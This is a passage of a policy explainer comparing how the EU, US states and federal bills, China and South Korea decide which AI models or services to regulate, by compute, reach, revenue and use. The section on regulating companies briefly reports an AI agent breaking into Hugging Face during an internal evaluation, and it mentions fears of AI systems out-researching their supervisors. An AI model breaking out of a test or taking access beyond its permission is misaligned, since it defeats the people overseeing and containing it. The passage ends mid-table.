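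Counting businesses is a crude way to measure a model's reach. A company that opened an account and tried the model once could count the same as a toymaker whose bears use it to talk to a million children. The end-user criterion could correct for this, but any children who registered would probably have done so with the toymaker, not Aldwick.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest a solution in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, so reading an article that the model wrote does not count. Each company that gives many people access to a model would report its number of monthly users. Aldwick would report how many people use its chatbot and how many customers use its API, and the toymaker would report how many children talk to its bears.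 The Commission would then add up the figures for each model.

They consider this more reliable than surveying the public, because people often don't know which model they are using. Downloads and online mentions measure a model's popularity more than its use. But the study does not address whether the AI Act lets the Commission require such reports.

Röttger and colleagues argue that a widely used model can harm society without being especially capable. A slight political bias might barely affect one person, but it could shift public debate if millions of people used the model. The researchers think such harms are probably less severe than those feared from the most capable models, but are almost certainly happening already.

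It is less clear whether reach alone can justify a designation. One recital supports this, referring to high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular but unremarkable model could argue that its model lacks those capabilities and poses no such risk. The Commission could reply that Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and that "an impact" would add little if capabilities were always required. The Commission's reading seems stronger, but a designation based mainly on reach would probably be challenged in court.

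The Commission could also change the general threshold to account for how many users a model may affect, which is allowed by a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months and, if refused, again after another six months. The provider must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. For example, Aldwick might point out that most of its business customers had left.

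The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The extra duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

### When another firm changes the model

Many companies fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

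A third of the computation used to train Aldwick's larger model is 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To exceed that, the toymaker would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens of children's stories would take less than a millionth of the original computation. Aldwick would therefore remain the model's provider, and the toymaker would be responsible only for the bear. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, but expects more to do so as companies use more computation.

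A company that becomes the provider of a model by modifying it has to document only the modification and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the Commission replaces the unknown figure with one of its general thresholds. The limit becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if it does not.

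This means a customer that modifies Aldwick's smaller model could become a model provider if Aldwick keeps its training figures secret. If the customer knows the original took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it can use up to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> without becoming a provider. If it can't find out, the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is 90 times lower.

The rule of thumb also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If another company adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training to the smaller model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. But the company has used less than a third of the original computation, so the rule of thumb does not make it the provider, and Aldwick had no part in the change. The Commission could still treat the other company as the provider if it found that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

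A company can become a model's provider without modifying it. Suppose Aldwick supplied its model only outside the EU and clearly prohibited its use in the EU, but the toymaker still built it into bears for European shops. The Commission would treat the toymaker as the provider.

### Open-source models

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. If Aldwick released its smaller model as open source, it would not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that use the model. It also would not need to appoint a representative in the EU if it were based elsewhere.

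It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it or how the developer respected copyright.

To qualify, Aldwick would have to publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The licence would have to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Banning commercial use would disqualify the model, as would requiring companies with many users to buy a separate licence. Aldwick could place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

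Aldwick could not charge for the model either. The Commission also counts it as payment if people can use the model only on Aldwick's own website, where they see paid advertisements. Aldwick could still sell optional support.

The exemption would not apply to Aldwick's larger model, no matter how open its licence, unless the Commission accepted that the model posed no systemic risk. Aldwick would also keep its duties if it uploaded the model to a site such as Hugging Face, because the developer remains the provider.

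### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and another 22 that may have. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the current total is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its lower scenario and about 80 in its higher one.

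These figures are estimates, because many developers do not publish details of their training. For some models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, its estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. With an error that large, a model such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI estimates this way at 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, could be above or below the threshold.

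The Commission should have better figures, since providers must report their own. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no list appears to be public, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model by decision, although it has been able to since 2 August 2025. It has less need for such decisions than under the Digital Services Act, because models above the compute threshold are covered automatically.

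The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, seems to have its own view of which models are covered. It has held compliance talks with providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety and security requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

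Anyone can look up ChatGPT on the Commission's list of designated services, but the public has no comparable way to check the status of the model behind it. Companies that modify a model also need to know its status, because if they don't know how much computation went into the original, their limit depends on whether the model has systemic risk. The higher limit is 100 times the lower one. Without a public list, these companies may have to rely on the original developer to tell them which applies.

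## Does training compute pick out the right models?

The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) sets one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Legislators chose training compute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. But developers keep finding ways to improve models without more training. American legislators have also added tests based on a company's revenue and spending.

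### What a regulator learns from training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended compute as a first filter because a regulator can learn a model's training compute before the model exists. The regulator would examine models with high training compute, then use tests of what they can do to help decide which ones need strict rules.

A very large training run is also hard to hide. With 10,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, Aldwick would need almost ten months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To finish in a month, it would need about 100,000 chips, and someone would have to buy or rent them, house them and supply the electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no other input to AI has the same combination of properties as computing power. Outsiders can see roughly how big a data centre is,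 but not how good a company's algorithms are.

These traces show that a run is very large, but they are much less useful for a run close to the threshold, where a regulator would need the developer's own records.

### How models improve without more training compute

Hooker objected in a 2024 paper that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

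One reason is that algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025 would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028, far below California's threshold.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable model can fall well below the thresholds. When it came out in January 2025, it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

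Regulators could try to correct for better algorithms by using "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by a measure of how efficiently the developer used them. If Aldwick's methods were four times as efficient as a reference model's, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would count as 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But someone would have to estimate that efficiency, which is hard because companies keep their best methods secret.

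Distillation causes a similar problem. It can give a small model much of a larger model's ability, but the EU doesn't count the larger model's training compute towards the small model's total.

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) focuses on inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. A model can reason at length before it replies, or attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose Aldwick's smaller model finds a working way to break into a program in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed, and the attacker can recognise it because it works. At 20,000 tokens each, the 300 attempts take about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train the model. In this way, a model below the threshold may match one above it.

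This method works best where success is easy to check, as in hacking. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much inference, though he cites a result in which performance kept improving as the computation grew 10,000-fold. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has made models better at using extra computation. The software around a model can also make it more capable, for example by helping a hacking agent recognise flaws.

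A legislator could count inference too, but ordinary use would soon dominate the total. If Aldwick's chatbot gives 500 million short answers a day, at 10<sup>14</sup> operations each, it will use 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 200 days without becoming any more capable. Counting only the computation used on a single task would avoid this problem, but then a model's legal class would depend on what each customer did with it.

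The largest models are still the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, since better software and extra inference improve large models as well as small ones. But a regulator can't safely assume that a model below the threshold is harmless. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers increasingly agree that training-compute thresholds are useful for screening models but are not enough on their own.

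### A fixed threshold in a growing field

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. It also forecasts that the yearly increase will keep growing, which could leave regulators with more models than they can supervise.

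Many of those models will no longer be advanced by then, while some of the most efficient new ones will be below the threshold. Raising the threshold would remove the outdated models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) compared three possible thresholds for training compute. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> was above the most advanced models of the time, where abilities would be hard to predict. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> was level with those models, so models at the threshold might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would be the most cautious, but could burden developers unnecessarily. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released that February, is well above 10<sup>26</sup>, so the comparison was out of date within weeks of publication, if not before.

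The threshold could instead depend on the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch 14 to 16 models a year. That number is manageable, but a company's model would stop being covered whenever a rival trained a much bigger one, even though the company's model would be no less dangerous than before. Aldwick also couldn't be sure where the threshold was if its rivals kept their training figures secret.

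Counting a model's users, as Röttger and colleagues proposed, would identify models that can affect public opinion, but it would miss a little-used model that helps one person make a weapon.

### California and New York add a revenue test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

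The operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Aldwick could not stay below the threshold by renaming the last stage of training. They do not include inference for customers.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added the revenue test in 2025 to avoid overburdening small startups, and initially set the threshold at $100 million. The committee's later *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that they raised it to $500 million in response to opposition. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer, so the legislature will have to change the compute threshold if it becomes outdated.

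New York's RAISE Act has a similar test and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, and that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" at its thresholds. The revenue test probably does little to change companies' behaviour, since few would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. The compute test is easier to avoid. Aldwick could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, lose very little capability, and make up the difference by using more compute at inference.

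The revenue test also uses the previous year's figure, so if Aldwick's revenue grew from $100 million to $2 billion in one year, it would have only the lighter duties during that year.

### Should the law regulate companies instead?

One alternative is to regulate the companies that develop advanced AI, whatever the size of each model, because some of the worst risks arise inside a company before it sells anything. For example, thieves could steal an unfinished model, or an AI agent could break out of a test.

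In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have covered it.

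A rule for the whole company would also cover its unreleased models. It also suits duties that a company can carry out only as an organisation, such as keeping its computers secure and protecting whistleblowers. Companies and regulators would have less reason to argue over whether an update is a new model.

SB 53 already works partly this way. If Aldwick trained a huge model for internal use and sold only a small model distilled from it, the huge model would still make Aldwick a frontier developer.

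The main difficulty is choosing which companies to cover. An investor-funded laboratory can train an advanced model without earning any revenue. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small firm that distils another company's model or removes the safeguards from an open one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a firm with few staff and no sales may be able to afford it.

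Large companies also do many things besides AI. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies worth $1 billion or more should need a charter approved by Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Her framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Depending on how legislators defined the term, a carmaker worth $50 billion could need such a charter because it trains a small model to answer customers' questions.

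Using both tests avoids much of this. A company with a very large training run or research budget would come under the law, and its duties would cover its internal work as well as its products. The carmaker would be exempt, and so would the small firm with a dangerous model, unless the regulator could designate that firm separately.

### Whom would the federal bills cover?

No federal law in the United States sets duties of this kind. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, with one compute threshold and two revenue tiers. Companies with revenue of $50 million would have had basic duties, and those with $500 million would have had heavier ones, including audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies in the upper tier.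 *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the lower tier would be almost empty because nearly every company that could afford to reach the compute threshold was already in the upper one.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, explains that compute alone would be enough to put a developer in the basic tier. The bill added a spending test to cover laboratories that have investors but no revenue. About five companies would be in the top tier.

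A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and so release older models from the law as the field advanced. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower the thresholds. The official would need that power to cover a model as efficient as DeepSeek's.

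| US measure | Status in early December 2026 | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Great American AI Act | Draft from June | A compute threshold | Revenue of $50 million or $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | A compute threshold | Revenue and spending thresholds |
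| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Training cost above $100 million | At least $500 million earned from the system |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework from October | None | Approval by Congress from a value of $1 billion |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Covering a developer unnecessarily would do more harm under this bill than under California's SB 53, because the developer could lose months of sales waiting for a licence instead of having to write some extra documents. Compute alone would be a crude test for such a heavy requirement, and the bill would work better if a large training run only triggered an examination.

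The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would therefore have to identify the companies well before their models had customers, so a threshold based on a model's revenue would come too late. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill is for "frontier" AI but gives no threshold.

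The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so covering a company unnecessarily would do less damage than under the other two bills. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, but warn that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. By then, a compute threshold written today could be badly out of date.

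### Models chosen without a published test

While Congress debated thresholds, the Trump administration restricted individual models without publishing a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most advanced models. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

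Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department used export controls, which normally restrict what a company can sell or send abroad. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, discusses this "unprecedented" step in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho).

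On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in much the same way, but it adds a public threshold for training compute. The European Commission must also let a company respond before rejecting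 its case for an exemption.

Without a published test, nobody can check whether the government treats similar models alike. Cody notes that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere while Anthropic's models were offline. If the government restricted those models because of their hacking ability, it should have restricted rival models with the same ability. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

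How a company treats the government may also affect the decision. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Whether a company cooperates does not show whether its model is safe.

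There is still a case for letting officials name a model, because legislators can't write a threshold for every ability in advance. Mythos's hacking ability, for example, came as a surprise. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the system, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials could then act just as quickly, but they would have to give reasons that a judge could test.

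### Matching the measure to the risk

For hacking and biological weapons, the best measure is what a model can do. A regulator can use training compute to identify early which models to test. The tests should give the model many attempts and good software tools, because an attacker would use both.

For emotional dependence or political influence, the number of users and the time they spend with the product matter more than training compute. Aldwick's companion app could harm a lonely teenager even if it ran on a small, old model, so a compute threshold would be of little use here.

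Another fear is that companies will hand AI research over to AI systems, which could then improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. A company could do this with models that have no outside users. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require companies to limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities or the resources used to develop them. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended creating a power to cap the amount of compute a company may devote to having AI do AI research. California's legislature returns on 7 December.

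Compute suits that purpose better than it suits the existing thresholds, because AI systems can't do research without it. But a company can run research and customer service on the same chips, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

A small firm that fine-tunes an open model to write malware would be below every threshold in the American laws and bills. A regulator could cover the firm only by designating it based on evidence of what the model can do, and someone would first have to notice the model and test it.

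## How do China and South Korea choose which AI services to supervise?

China's main test is whether a service could influence public opinion or move people to act. The test has no minimum for computing power, revenue or users, so a small firm below every American threshold could still need government clearance. Companion chatbots face a second set of rules that takes the number of users into account. South Korea considers a system's training compute, its purpose and the size of any foreign company behind it.

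### A test written for forums and microblogs

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not AI that a company or university uses only internally. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), adds duties for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

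The Measures do not define that phrase, which comes from rules that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued in 2018. According to the translation in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), it covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreaming and similar functions. It also covers any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

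Aldwick's companion app doesn't resemble anything in the first group. The second group is broad enough to include it, since an AI friend that talks to a million people could encourage them all to boycott a shop or join a protest. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* calls the scope somewhat unclear but says that the test generally covers every generative AI product open to the public.

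Under the 2018 rules, a provider must assess how it verifies users' real identities, logs their activity and prevents "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". It must also assess its arrangements for giving data and technical help to the police and state security bodies.

### Filing and registration

According to ChinaTalk, ordinary algorithm filing is largely a formality, but filing is harder for generative AI models because the authorities test each model directly, several times. Filing a generative model is therefore much like applying for a licence.

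A company that builds a product on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter process, registering with the regulator's local office. Each application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Two months earlier the totals were 1,112 and 731, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), so registrations are growing faster than filings.

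If Aldwick had filed its model in China and the toymaker used it in a talking bear, the toymaker would still have to register the bear's chatbot and assess its security. The cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry said in December 2026 that companies often assumed the model's developer was responsible for compliance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The bureau found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies whose filed and registered services it inspected. It also warned that completing the filing does not prove a service is safe.

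### Safety or political control?

An official question-and-answer document, Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists false information, misuse of personal information, data security and bias among the government's stated reasons for the 2023 Measures. These common worries about AI don't explain the choice of test, because a chatbot can leak medical records or discriminate against job applicants without influencing public opinion.

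Political control explains the test better. According to DigiChina's introduction to the 2018 rules, the Chinese government's cybersecurity concerns include services that could destabilise public opinion or help people mobilise. The 2023 Measures require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* argues that these requirements differ little from China's wider internet censorship, and that the CAC can interpret the values according to political priorities.

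The vagueness of the criterion helps the regulator. A company that cannot tell whether its chatbot has the capacity for social mobilisation is safer if it files, and a company that wants to pass repeated government tests has a reason to make its model avoid politics altogether.

### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

China's rules on companion chatbots have the more familiar purpose of protecting users from harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, write that the December 2025 draft expanded significantly beyond the early focus on content controls to address addiction and other psychological harms. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, supports the official case with a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors.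 Over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt, but only if they involve no such interaction. A Spanish tutoring service that also comforts a lonely pupil every night may therefore be covered.

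The final text kept the draft's user numbers. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, a provider must assess its service's safety and report to the provincial regulator in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like service or adds such a function.
- New technology significantly changes the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
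- The service may create risks to national security or the public interest.
- The authorities specify another reason.

Launching a service is enough to bring it under the rules, so the user thresholds determine when a growing service must be assessed again, not whether it is covered. The new assessment must examine, among other things, how long people use the service, how old they are and how it handles emergencies. The threshold of 100,000 users is also very low for China, at about one person in 14,000, whereas the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act starts at about one in ten people in the EU.

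Most of the duties apply to services of any size. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers also may not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Australia's parliament added a similar harm to its new law.

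The highest fine is only 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, but the authorities can take the stronger step of ordering a provider to stop the service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and reject or remove it if it has broken the rules.

### What happened to the companions

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent announced before 15 July that they would suspend custom characters and companion features in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's biggest chatbots. NetEase said it would close its companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China*. ByteDance gave Doubao users until mid-October to export their data. One user, who had spent more than two years with a companion, said it was like family and that her heart felt hollow (The Straits Times' *‘Like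 my lover’*).

The rules ban virtual partners only for minors, but these companies withdrew the features from adults too, along with tutors and assistants that users had designed with the same tools. One likely reason is that a company can't know in advance which of millions of user-made characters will become someone's virtual partner. Removing them all is cheaper than checking ages and watching each relationship for signs of dependence. Some companies may return with approved products. The 133 services that completed national filing in September and October included one for human-like interaction.

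Adults who lost an AI companion in July may not have found a friend to replace it. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also support people who turn to AI for comfort.

Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules need to define key concepts better, leave unclear which companies are responsible, and use too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable people. They would take a user's mental state into account and separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. A depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old, but a company would have to collect very sensitive information to find out who is depressed.

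The companion rules also restrict political content. The article that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Companion services must therefore be careful about what their AI says on politics, even in private conversations with adults.

### South Korea's three kinds of regulated AI

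South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates high-performance AI, high-impact AI and generative AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government describes the Act mainly as a way to help the domestic AI industry grow, with basic safeguards added.

The decree that implements the Act sets a threshold for high-performance AI of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer of a system that meets all three conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to respond to safety incidents.

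When the Act took effect, the science ministry believed that no existing model met all the conditions. The conditions beyond compute must have ruled out some models, because Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was already more than four times the compute threshold. These added conditions make the rule less crude than a compute threshold alone, but they also make it less predictable, as the risk test does in Canada's bill.

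High-impact AI depends on use. The Act lists these areas, and the government can add others by decree:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- healthcare and medical devices
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a public service
- the assessment of pupils, from nursery to secondary school.

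A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Under the draft decree, officials were to consider factors such as how often risks to basic rights arise and the nature of the field (Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*). Businesses offering high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its decisions, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records.

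The transparency rules for generative AI have the widest reach. Providers must tell people that they are using AI and label what it generates.

### Local representatives and deferred fines

The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea. A company without an address there must appoint a local representative, who answers to the government on its behalf, if it passes any one of three thresholds. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives them as:

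- total revenue above 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of more than 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The US International Trade Administration puts the two revenue figures at about $662 million and $6.6 million. It adds that a company fined for ignoring a government order may also need a representative. The user test counts users only from October to December, so a chatbot that became very popular in February would not meet it until the following year.

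The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. A company that breaks the high-impact rules can be fined only if it ignores a corrective order from the ministry (Chambers' *Doing Business In*, 2026). No fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December.

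So far the ministry has mostly given advice. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Eight months after the law took effect, companies were still confused about what to label and what counted as high-impact, even though the ministry had published detailed guidelines.

### Too broad or too weak?

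Critics of South Korea's law disagree about its faults. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, says that the law's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that its labelling and compute thresholds are blunt. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, had serious concerns about how systems would be classed as high-impact under the draft decree.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues the opposite, that the law is "largely an empty shell". It notes that most businesses that use AI without building it have few responsibilities, and that the thresholds for requiring a local representative exempt all but the largest foreign companies. The point about thresholds is overstated for the second revenue threshold, because a fairly small AI company can earn $6.6 million a year. The criticism is stronger for penalties, since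 a $21,000 fine that in many cases applies only after a company defies an order is unlikely to worry OpenAI or Google.

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said in November that the law leaves it unclear who has which duties, and that it lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 address potential harms, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe*.

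### One companion app in both countries

Suppose Aldwick runs its companion app from outside China and South Korea and has no office in either country. The app uses Aldwick's larger model, which took 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and has 150,000 monthly users in each country.

| Rule | Fact about the app | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 public-opinion test | Anyone can use it | Probably a security assessment and filing |
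| China, 2026 companion rules | Continuing emotional interaction, over 100,000 monthly users | Assessments at launch and at 100,000 users, if the rules apply abroad |
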